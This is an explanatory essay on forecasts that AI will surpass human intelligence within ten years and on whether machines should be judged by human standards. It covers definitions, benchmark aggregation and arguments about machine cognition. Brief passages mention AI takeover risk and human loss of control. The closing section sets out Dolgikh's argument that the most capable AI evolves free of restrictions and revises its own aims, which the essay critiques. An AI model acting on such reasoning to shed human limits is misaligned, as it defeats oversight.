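# Will AI, robots and automation surpass human intelligence within ten years, and should they be judged by human standards?

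## The claim and the people who make it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do what people do by thinking, such as translating a sentence, proving a theorem or working out what a photograph shows. The best of these systems have improved quickly in the 2020s, and several people who build them, or who did the research behind them, now expect machines to overtake human intelligence within about ten years. The same forecast usually includes robots and automated machinery, and often the idea that these machines are so unlike human minds that people should not judge them as if they were human.

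Those are two claims. Put as narrowly as possible, they are:

- The date claim: by about 2036, AI systems, with or without robot bodies, will outperform humans in practically every domain that calls for intelligence.
- The standards claim: machines differ so much from human minds that nobody should judge them by human standards, meaning tests or thresholds that take what humans do or achieve as their measure.

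Events will settle the date claim, provided that people agree beforehand on what counts as outperforming humans. The standards claim is advice about how to measure, so nothing that happens by 2036 would settle it alone. A person could accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks machines need their own tests could still expect progress to stall next year, while someone who expects superhuman machines by 2030 could be content to use law exams and mathematics olympiads as proof.

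### AI, robots and automation

Public discussion tends not to distinguish between AI, robots and automation. An AI system, such as a chatbot that drafts letters, is a computer system for tasks that require intelligence when people do them. A robot is a programmable machine that moves and acts on physical things, like the arm that welds car doors in a factory. Automation is the use of a machine, such as a washing machine, to do a task that a person used to do, whether or not the machine learns or reasons.

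The categories overlap, but none of them contains another. A welding arm that repeats one fixed path is a robot and automates a welder's job, but it needs no AI. A washing machine automates laundry, but it is neither a robot in the ordinary sense nor an AI system. Software that ranks millions of videos for each viewer of a website is AI, but it has no body and does a job that no person ever did by hand. A bomb-disposal machine whose operator steers every movement is a robot, but it automates very little because a person still does the work from further away. A driverless taxi is a robot that uses AI to automate a driver's job.

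AI, robots and automation are different things, so evidence about one may reveal little about the others. A country could double its automation by buying washing machines without making anything in it more intelligent. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, makes a similar distinction in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He divides the economy into digital and physical intelligence, and says that AI remains somewhat confined to the digital side because it lacks "end effectors", engineers' term for the hand or tool at the end of a robot's arm. Humanoid robots are meant to supply these. His businesses are divided the same way. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, his AI company is developing systems for cognitive work such as programming, while Tesla manufactures humanoids.

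### Human-like and human-level

Much of the argument over standards also depends on the difference between "human-like" and "human-level". A human-like system works or behaves as a human mind does, however well it performs. A human-level system performs as well as humans on stated tasks, by whatever method. A pocket calculator is far above human level at multiplication but is not human-like. A program that a psychologist writes to reproduce children's mistakes in subtraction is human-like, although it is designed to get answers wrong.

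AI companies mostly talk about AI's level of ability. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), an announcement from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The phrase describes how capable the researcher should be without specifying how it would think. Journalists more readily mix ability with humanlike thinking. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* uses "human-level" in its headline and, a few lines later, describes a race to build AI "that can think like a human". Google's AI chief may well believe both predictions, but a machine could match human ability without thinking like a human.

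### Who has given dates, and in what words

In May 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would exceed "expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI system able to do well across a wide range of tasks.

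"Conceivable" is a weak claim, since even an event with one chance in twenty is conceivable. Six weeks later, when Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced the research team mentioned above, they went somewhat further, writing that superintelligence seemed far off but "we believe it could arrive this decade". OpenAI explained in a footnote that the team had chosen to prepare for superintelligence, and not merely for AGI, because the speed of the technology's development was very uncertain. That is a reason to plan for an early arrival, but not to expect one. About a year later, Altman was saying that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, according to *What is AI superintelligence?*, an explainer from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so three thousand days would fall within that period and four thousand would not.

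Musk has been much less guarded. In the July 2026 interview, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him what the world would be like in ten years. He said he would expect AI by then to be "far greater than the sum of human intelligence", and added that "AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", a figure he called a guess. He was thus describing an expectation for 2036 and a possibility for about 2031, but the possibility made the news. Ingham (2026) quotes him accurately in the text of *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, but the headline changes "may" to "will" and drops "the sum of". The omission matters because surpassing one person's intelligence is a much smaller feat than surpassing that of eight billion people combined.

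On control, Musk's recorded words are also less clear-cut than the coverage. The Economist subtitled its shorter video, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), "humans will no longer be in control in ten years". That wording comes from a question by Minton Beddoes, who asked whether he was sure of it. He answered "I think it is unlikely", which on its own could pass for a denial. But he went on to compare the gap between AI and humans with the gap between humans and chimpanzees (he muddled the terms, but the sense is clear) and said it was hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge. Just before, he had said it would be vanity to think that he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. The subtitle is therefore a fair reading, though he was giving a probability, not a certainty. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, went further and reported that he had predicted bots would be in charge of the world by 2036.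 He gave no such date. The Economist's own article says he thinks AI will control almost everything "eventually".

His predicted dates have also changed. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform humans at everything between 2030 and 2040 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). In April 2024 he projected that AI could beat any individual human by the end of 2025, and all humans combined within the following five years (AzerNEWS, *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*). At Davos in January 2026 he said AI could beat any individual human by the end of 2026. Mehta describes this as a shrinking timeline, which is right for 2017 to 2024. After that, the date for beating any individual human slipped by a year, and the date for beating all humans combined went from 2030 at the latest to about 2031.

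Then, in September 2026, Musk posted that AI "will beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. He was replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science, so Musk may have meant only scientific fields. As Mehta points out, it is also unclear what beating a field means.

He has predicted the number of robots more readily than the date they will surpass humans. AzerNEWS quotes a post in which he agrees, without giving a year, that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields of human activity". The same article reports his prediction of about a billion humanoid robots by 2036. That is a forecast about manufacturing, and it could come true even if the robots were clumsy.

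Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives the shortest timeline of anyone here who runs a major laboratory and has spoken since the start of October 2026. That month he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI could be two to three years away, saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." According to Tom's Guide, he said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030, possibly sooner, in May 2026. On that account, the latest date in his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) cautions that other outlets cite different earlier figures, so the dispute is over his exact earlier estimates, not whether his timeline has shortened.

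Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so he is forecasting that AI will match people, not yet that it will surpass them. His standard for a match is high. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. In April 2026 he still listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems to solve. Tom's Guide reports that he has acknowledged meaning some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously. His estimate may still be sincere, but this is a reason to treat it as partly meant to influence those audiences.

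Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gives the widest range. On the American television programme *Firing Line* in November 2026, he estimated that AI would be more intelligent than humans in three to ten years. This estimate is paraphrased in an agency report in the Hindi newspaper *Amar Ujala* (2026), so his exact wording may have been stronger or weaker. The headline, which translates as "AI could become more intelligent than humans in three years", leaves out the ten-year end of his range.

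A different three-year figure, wrongly attributed to Hinton, circulated the same week. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, but he gave no date. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the other speaker, former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover is also a different event from the one in the date claim, since a system good enough at hacking and deception might seize control while remaining worse than people at many other things.

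Here are the forecasts side by side, with the years calculated from when each person spoke. They include a remark that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made at Davos in January 2025.

| Who and when | What would happen | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, May 2023 | AI exceeds experts in most domains ("conceivable") | by 2033 | OpenAI |
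| Leike and Sutskever, July 2023 | Superintelligence arrives ("could") | by about 2030 | OpenAI |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027–2028 | Free Press Journal |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence ("may") | about 2031 | The Economist |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | Free Press Journal |
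| Hinton, November 2026 | AI is more intelligent than humans | 2029–2036 | Amar Ujala |

All six predictions fall within ten years of when they were made, but they do not all describe the same event. Outperforming almost any individual is much easier than outperforming everyone combined, so a system could pass Amodei's test and still fail Musk's for years. Most of the speakers also have a stake in AI. The Economist remarks that Musk's decision to look on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests", and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run laboratories that gain when people believe their products are about to change everything. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has no laboratory to promote, though he was drawing on a forthcoming book. How much weight these guesses deserve depends on the record of earlier forecasts and on what larger surveys of experts find.

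### The defenders of separate standards

None of these forecasters argues for the standards claim. They all measure machines against people, whether experts, almost all humans, the sum of humanity or Einstein, and so place both on the same scale. Musk puts chimpanzees lower on that scale and AI higher. Hinton, in Field's report, likens a human supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult, though the gap could be much greater. He thinks machines may differ from us in an important way, because being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are separate things. But that worry is about what a machine would pursue, and he still ranks its intelligence against ours.

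Mostly other people argue for separate standards, chiefly researchers who compare human and machine cognition. Korteling and colleagues (2021) make the case at length, and they place human-like general AI on "a far-off horizon". Dolgikh (2025) is the other main advocate.

Korteling and colleagues' phrase is about human-like AI, while the forecasts are about the level of intelligence AI will reach, so the two camps may not be opponents. Musk told The Economist that in five years or so there would be nothing AI could not do better than humans, "apart from being human, perhaps". A machine might then overtake people without ever resembling them, and both camps could be right. But judging whether it has overtaken them requires a standard that applies to both, and so far everyone who has offered a date has measured by humans. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can hold both claims at once.

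## What it would mean to surpass human intelligence

People who say that machines will surpass human intelligence may mean that a machine will be better than people at one task, better than a typical professional in most occupations, better than the best human at everything, or better than all humans together. Evidence that settles one of these claims may do little to settle the next.

### Four senses of "surpass"

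A repeatable contest can show whether a machine surpasses humans at a single task. Calculators beat every human at long division, and chess programs beat the strongest players. In *Superintelligent*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) grades machines within a single domain. A "par-human" machine does about as well as most people. A "weakly superhuman" one beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time, and a "strongly superhuman" one beats everyone by a wide margin. A separate grade, "optimal", covers cases where nobody could do better. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, so no machine can surpass a child who plays carefully.

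Occupations are harder, because each one combines many tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, a review of definitions of AGI, cite two versions of the comparison. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. "Acceptably" is a lower bar than "outperform", and surveys of forecasters often use a much higher bar than either, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers. To confirm the claim about typical professionals, one would want to see machines do whole jobs for months, in more than half of all occupations, with results that informed judges prefer to the professionals' own.

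No test fully measures whether a machine can do a person's job. One of the closest is OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for AI). *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and bases them on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A machine that beats professionals on these tasks has shown that it can do important parts of their jobs, but not that it can do the whole job. A lawyer, for example, also has to find out which memo the client needs.

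Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why that further step is easy to get wrong. One study may test a model on exam questions, another may test a product built on the model, and a third may assess the product's work after a person has checked it. Even if all three are sound, together they support a conclusion about the job only if they concern the same system, the same kind of case and the same outcome. In his example, vendors advertised legal-research software as free of hallucinations (false or invented answers) because of how they had built it, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

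Whether AI counts as having surpassed human intelligence can also depend on how a definition is worded. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that today's systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, those based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on psychologists' models of human ability or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions gave no answer, for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones scored all of this alone, and another reader might classify some cases differently, but "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" would still leave unspecified which humans, which tasks and under what conditions.

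Surpassing human intelligence could mean being "better than the best human at everything", which at least specifies the humans to compare against. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A single counterexample would refute the claim that a machine meets this definition, but no finite number of contests could prove it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is slightly weaker. It requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which allows exceptions but doesn't specify how many.

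Yudkowsky suggests that if a machine is superintelligent, no person should be able to predict which way its estimates will be wrong, or think of a plan that serves its goal better than its own plan does. A single better plan would count against the claim that the machine is superintelligent. This is difficult to check in practice because people would have to know the machine's goal and understand both plans well enough to compare them.

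The best translator and the best mathematician are different people, so requiring a machine to beat the best human at everything means comparing it with many specialists at once. A machine could fall short of those specialists in a dozen fields and still be more capable overall than any person who has ever lived.

Musk's forecast about the sum of human intelligence goes further still, as does Bostrom's description of a machine that reaches parity with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity". Neither man explains how to calculate that total. Intelligence can't be added up across people the way lifting capacity can, because what a group can work out depends on how its members organise themselves. A thousand people who cannot follow a proof will not follow it by sitting in the same room, but five specialists who divide up a problem may solve one that none of them could have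 solved alone. There is no standard arrangement of people in which to measure humanity's combined intelligence.

One could instead compare output, for example a year of machine science with a year of human science. But scientists already use AI, so somebody would have to decide which discoveries to credit to the machines. The closest thing we could observe is probably a machine solving a problem that a whole profession has tried and failed to solve. That would show the machine had outdone the profession on that problem, given the effort people had put in so far. Nobody knows how many such problems, in how many fields, a machine would have to solve to outdo humanity. Of the four senses, the one about occupations is the most demanding that events could plausibly settle by 2036 to most people's satisfaction.

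### Intelligence on a single scale

All this would be simpler if intelligence were one quantity, like height. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call that assumption the linear model. It ranks every intelligent being on one scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, AGI roughly level with humans and superintelligence above them. On that scale, Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, ranks below people because chess is all it can do.

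Much talk about the future of AI depends on this picture, including Musk's comparison with chimpanzees and Hinton's with a five-year-old. The idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones, is usually illustrated with an exponential curve, and the curve must plot some quantity.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count. One researcher could sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight each type, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another could choose different types and weights,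 defend them equally well, and get a very different number.

They also question where humans are placed on the scale, since a scale based on what people happen to do well will rank people highly. People are good at learning languages and recognising objects in a cluttered room, but they are bad at holding more than a few things in mind, and nobody calculates a hundred digits of pi in their head.

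Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw partly on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for machines that far exceed humans in some abilities and fall far below them in others. (The term alludes to savant syndrome, a label that Chilson and Schwitzgebel note many autistic people object to.) Schneider argues that such a machine need not resemble a normal human at any stage of its development. Its makers would have to dumb down its strongest skills to create that resemblance. This is compatible with a linear scale of intelligence, since systems with different mixes of abilities could reach the same overall level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the overall level is well defined. They describe AI as having "strange intelligence," which is superhuman at some tasks, worse than human at others, and liable to errors that few people would make.

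From this they predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different architecture. That seems to me the weakest step. A calculator's architecture is nothing like a brain's, and people have kept no advantage over it in long division. A different design is a reason to expect different strengths at any given moment, but not a reason to expect any particular human strength to last.

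Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, goes further in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has a scientific way to do this. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at many other mental tasks.

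Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be best at everything, because improving one quality means giving up some of another. After two centuries of industry, there are machines that run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of artificial minds. He concedes that somebody might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that he could be wrong.

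### Replies to the case against a single scale

One reply to the complaint about arbitrary weights is that abilities might be correlated closely enough for a single number to summarise them, which would largely answer it. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with one score per person, called the general factor, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's results. If abilities rise and fall together, the choice of weights hardly matters, because nearly any weighting will put the same people near the top.

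Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, show the same pattern more strongly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after he removed the trend over time. Other researchers found similar results with bigger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 65.6%.

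The factor may be getting weaker. Krakauer found that, on four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that specialise in long chains of reasoning. But the later group had only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm anything.

These results count against Kelly's trade-offs, at least among language models, since the abilities have mostly improved together. Krakauer reports that most of the remaining correlations turn negative, averaging −0.24, once he removes the general factor, but I don't think this is good evidence of trade-offs. Removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces what is left of the scores to cancel out, and the correlations among five equally variable remainders would average −0.25 by arithmetic alone.

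The larger problem for the question of surpassing humans is that these studies compare language models with one another. They don't test people, and none of the benchmarks includes a physical task such as folding a shirt. Abilities may not correlate at all when people are compared with machines, and then the result depends heavily on how each ability is weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a related point about IQ tests. Language models can already score above the human average on them, but almost nobody concludes that the models match people in general, because a correlation between solving puzzles and other abilities in one species need not hold outside it.

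Another reply avoids weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. Any sensible rule for combining scores will then rank it at least as high, whatever the weights. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly this way in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, arguing that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standards. Kelly seems to understand the idea, since he predicts that no single machine will do everything people do better than they do. He is therefore claiming that dominance won't happen, not that the idea is meaningless.

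Dominance is a demanding standard, and it can fail even between successive models from one company. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of business workflows (69% against 60%) and reasoning over professional documents (31% against 27%). But Astra scored about 45 points lower on a version of GDPval that uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. On the usual chess scale, a 45-point gap means losing about 56 comparisons in 100. Which of the two models is more intelligent? Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, lists that kind of question among those to which researchers have no good answer.

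Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proposes to settle such cases by an election in which each environment where two systems could act "votes" for the one that earns more reward there. This makes the comparison mathematically exact, but somebody still has to choose a rule for which groups of voters win, and that choice raises the same problem as choosing weights. Alexander has also responded to the objection that intelligences may have no single order, remarking that the same is true of people and psychologists study IQ anyway.

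Russell's other argument against Kelly is about chimpanzees. They probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so humans aren't better than them at everything. By Kelly's reasoning it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter, which Russell observes is little comfort to a species that survives because humans allow it to. I find this persuasive as an argument about danger, because it shows that one species can end up in control of another without being better at everything. But it weights abilities by how much power they bring. That weighting is chosen for a particular purpose, and someone who wanted to hire a translator or prove theorems would choose a different one.

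### A worked example

Suppose a skilled human scores 1 on each of three abilities. An invented machine scores 1,000 at arithmetic, 1.2 at translation and 0.1 at folding laundry, where each score is its speed at work of equal quality. Has the machine surpassed the human? Here are four ways to combine the scores:

| Rule | Human | Machine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 334 | Far above human |
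| Geometric mean | 1 | 4.9 | Above human |
| Harmonic mean | 1 | 0.28 | Below human |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.1 | Far below human |

The ordinary mean adds the three scores and divides by three, so the enormous arithmetic score outweighs the other two. Even if arithmetic had only 0.1% of the weight, the machine would still come out ahead. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, so a tenfold weakness cancels a tenfold strength. With the other two abilities weighted equally, laundry would need about 61% of the weight before the machine fell behind. The minimum is the score for the weakest ability.

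The harmonic mean gives the machine's overall speed relative to the human's on a job that takes the human three hours, one on each ability. The machine finishes the arithmetic in under four seconds and the translation in 50 minutes, but the laundry takes it ten hours. It needs nearly 11 hours in all, so it works at 0.28 of the human's speed. If the employer sends the laundry out, the machine does the remaining two hours' work in 50 minutes, more than twice as fast as the human.

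So the rule isn't always arbitrary, because the work can determine it once somebody specifies the work. If engineers raised the laundry score to 1.1, the machine would dominate and all four rules would give the same result.

The same thing happens with real scores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divides cognition into ten abilities and gives each a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 27% and its 2025 model GPT-5 got 57%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He recalculates the scores with a formula that covers all four rules in the table:

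$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the $s$ values are the scores and $n$ is the number of abilities. The result is the ordinary mean when $p$ is 1 and the harmonic mean when $p$ is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ approaches negative infinity. The lower $p$ is, the less a high score on one ability makes up for a low score on another.

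Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary mean (a point more than in the original), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The last two are so low because GPT-5 scored zero on one ability, storing new long-term memories. Strictly, one zero should make the geometric mean zero as well. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth, and a number a thousand times larger would have roughly doubled the 16%. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and gives 24%. That is a reasonable compromise, but he also chose the range of $p$.

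### Whether both claims can be true

Whether someone can hold both the date claim and the standards claim depends on which human standards they reject. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that some definitions of AGI require human-like processes, while others require only certain outcomes.

Someone can use human results as a reference without requiring machines to work the way people do. Readers can compare a program's translations with those of good translators and decide which are better, whether or not the program understands a sentence as a bilingual person does. This view is compatible with the date claim in all four senses, although there is still no measure for humanity as a whole. Critics of a single scale do something similar in practice. Kelly compares machines with people on one ability when he says that a calculator beats people at mathematics, and he objects only to adding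 the abilities up.

Someone who rejects human results as well can no longer say that machines will surpass people, even if a neutral test is available. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that predictions are subject to an objective scoring rule, because there is only one reality to check them against. A weather forecast, for example, is right or wrong regardless of who made it. But a machine's score shows only how good its forecasts are. To learn whether it has surpassed human forecasters, one has to compare its score with theirs, and so use human results as the standard.

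AI models can be ranked against each other without a human baseline. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks them by Elo rating, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866 and Muse Wonder Full second at 1,857. These ratings help somebody choose between the two models, but they can't be used to judge whether either is better than an accountant.

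## The argument that machine intelligence differs in kind

The standards claim depends on machine intelligence differing from human intelligence in kind and not only in degree. Two things differ in degree when one has more of a quality they share, as a fast runner has more speed than a slow one. They differ in kind when one has a quality the other lacks, or when no common measure fits both. If machines only had more speed and memory than people, there would be little reason to give up human standards, since a stopwatch made for sprinters can also time a racing car.

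### Korteling and colleagues' argument

Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case for a fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence. Their work, partly funded by the Dutch defence ministry, addresses the need for people in military or policy teams to understand accurately what the AI they work alongside can do. Words such as "partner" and "buddy" may mislead them.

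The argument starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to realize complex goals". Korteling and colleagues prefer it to the many definitions of AI that are circular or take human thought as the model. Tegmark's definition doesn't mention people, so a machine or a visitor from another planet could be intelligent without thinking as humans do.

They then compare brains and computers as physical systems:

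| Feature | Brains | Digital systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying skills | Each person has to learn a skill separately | Engineers can copy a learned skill to every similar system |
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres per second along a nerve | Close to the speed of light |
| Connection | People communicate through language and gesture | Systems can link directly and share algorithms |
| Upgrading | Hardly possible | Engineers can add storage and processing power |
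| Energy | Less than a light bulb | Enough to power a village, for a supercomputer of comparable performance |

Korteling and colleagues next argue that human reasoning would make a poor standard anyway. Over more than a billion years, evolution refined the nervous system for perception and movement, including finding food and escaping danger. Abstract reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old and had to evolve from that older machinery. They think this explains why abstract reasoning is so limited. Working memory handles only about 10 to 50 bits per second, people cannot attend to two demanding tasks at once, and they forget much of what they learn.

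Psychologists have also described more than 200 biases, or systematic errors, in human thinking. Korteling and colleagues trace many of them to the way nerve cells work. In lateral inhibition, for example, active cells suppress their neighbours, which exaggerates contrasts. This helps an animal pick out the edge of an object, but it may also lead people to give evidence the wrong weight when they judge probabilities.

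Finally, they argue that people confuse what is hard for them with what is complex. Most people find it much harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a photograph, although recognising the friend takes far more computation (Moravec's paradox). They conclude that human intelligence is one form among many, and "not the golden standard for general intelligence". A machine with general intelligence would probably have a completely different profile of abilities.

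### Whether these are differences in kind

Most of the differences in the table are differences of degree. Light travels about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signal, but both speeds can be measured in metres per second. Energy use also has a common unit, and the brain is more energy-efficient. Korteling and colleagues describe human language as a link with limited bandwidth, which makes it a slower version of the links between computers.

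The best candidate for a difference in kind is that a machine's skills can be copied, whereas a pianist cannot transfer her playing to a pupil overnight, however long she has practised. Copying also matters for how people judge machines, because a thousand copies of one driving program amount to a single driver, unlike a thousand learners who each pass a driving test. Any flaw in the program will be present in every car that uses it.

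Different hardware does not by itself imply a different kind of intelligence. Korteling and colleagues accept that intelligence is a matter of information and computation, whatever the system is made of. An abacus and a calculator, for example, work by different physical means but produce the same sums. Korteling and colleagues reply that the material still determines which abilities come easily, which is plausible and supports their prediction that machines will have an unusual profile of abilities. But a poet and an engineer also have different profiles, and we do not usually conclude that their minds differ in kind.

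The premise that human reasoning is biased even counts against a difference in kind. Calling human reasoning biased means comparing it with logic and probability theory, and machines can be compared with those standards too. If people fall short of the standards and machines meet them, both are on one scale, although it isn't a human scale. The premise is still a good reason not to treat human reasoning as the ideal.

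In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos and the computer scientist Dominic Widdows argue that the greatest human achievements needed language together with invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. They find all of these except complex language in many other animals. Chimpanzees improve a tool step by step until it suits the termites they are after, and New Caledonian crows make hooks to catch insects. On this view, human intelligence differs even from a crow's in degree rather than in kind. The animal evidence also suggests that some ingredients of reasoning are much older than 100,000 years.

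Pothos and Widdows say that chatbots already exceed people in speed and memory, and that their linguistic competence is mostly equivalent to ours. They say the remaining gap is chatbots' lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. A defender of the difference in kind can reply that chatbots lack both entirely. This reply works for bodies until someone puts the same model into a robot, but it is less secure for awareness. Pothos and Widdows say only that awareness appears to be missing, and Korteling and colleagues give little argument for their assertion that machines will remain unconscious for the foreseeable future.

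### Dolgikh's divergence argument

Serge Dolgikh (2024), a computer scientist in Kyiv, claims in the preprint *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* that machines able to set their own objectives will move away from human ways of thinking, so we will be able to learn less and less about them from their similarity to humans. The journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* later published a revised version.

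His starting point is that a generally intelligent system has to succeed fairly evenly across everything its surroundings present. Nobody can describe a complex environment completely in advance. The system must therefore find out what works by trying variations and keeping the successful ones, as evolution does. Dolgikh then argues that outside restrictions can only hold this process back. If $V$ is the set of all variations open to the system, $V_R$ is the smaller set that its makers permit, and $\Omega$ measures success, then

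$$\max_{V} \Omega \;\geq\; \max_{V_R} \Omega$$

The best of all the options is at least as good as the best of the permitted ones, so the most capable systems would be those that evolve freely. Dolgikh expects such systems to form intentions, because deciding on an outcome and planning how to reach it is an effective way to act. He also expects them to reinterpret their basic purpose as they develop. A narrow purpose would rule out useful changes, while one as vague as "attain maximum goodness" would give no direction.

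Once a machine's aims depend on its own experience, they may differ from human aims. Dolgikh writes the distance between the two intelligences as an initial gap, $d_0$, plus an amount that depends on the difference in their rates of progress, $\Delta r$:

$$d = d_0 + f(\Delta r)$$

Biological evolution is extremely slow and machines can change quickly, so he expects the gap to grow, possibly at an accelerating rate.

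The argument needs several assumptions:

- Developers will let machines evolve with few outside limits, or will fail to stop them.
- No more controlled method leads to general intelligence. Dolgikh says only that the alternatives are "not obvious".
- Machines that evolve in this way will form and revise their own aims.
- They will develop in a different direction from humans, as well as faster.
- The distance between two intelligences is something that can be measured, at least in principle. Dolgikh assumes this and leaves the scale undefined.

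The first formula is true, but it proves less than he needs, because the two sides can be equal. A system that writes recipes performs just as well if its makers forbid arsenic, since none of the best recipes contain it. Developers can also make human approval part of $\Omega$, and then the most successful system is the one that people approve of most. Whether they can do this reliably is a serious question that the inequality does not settle.

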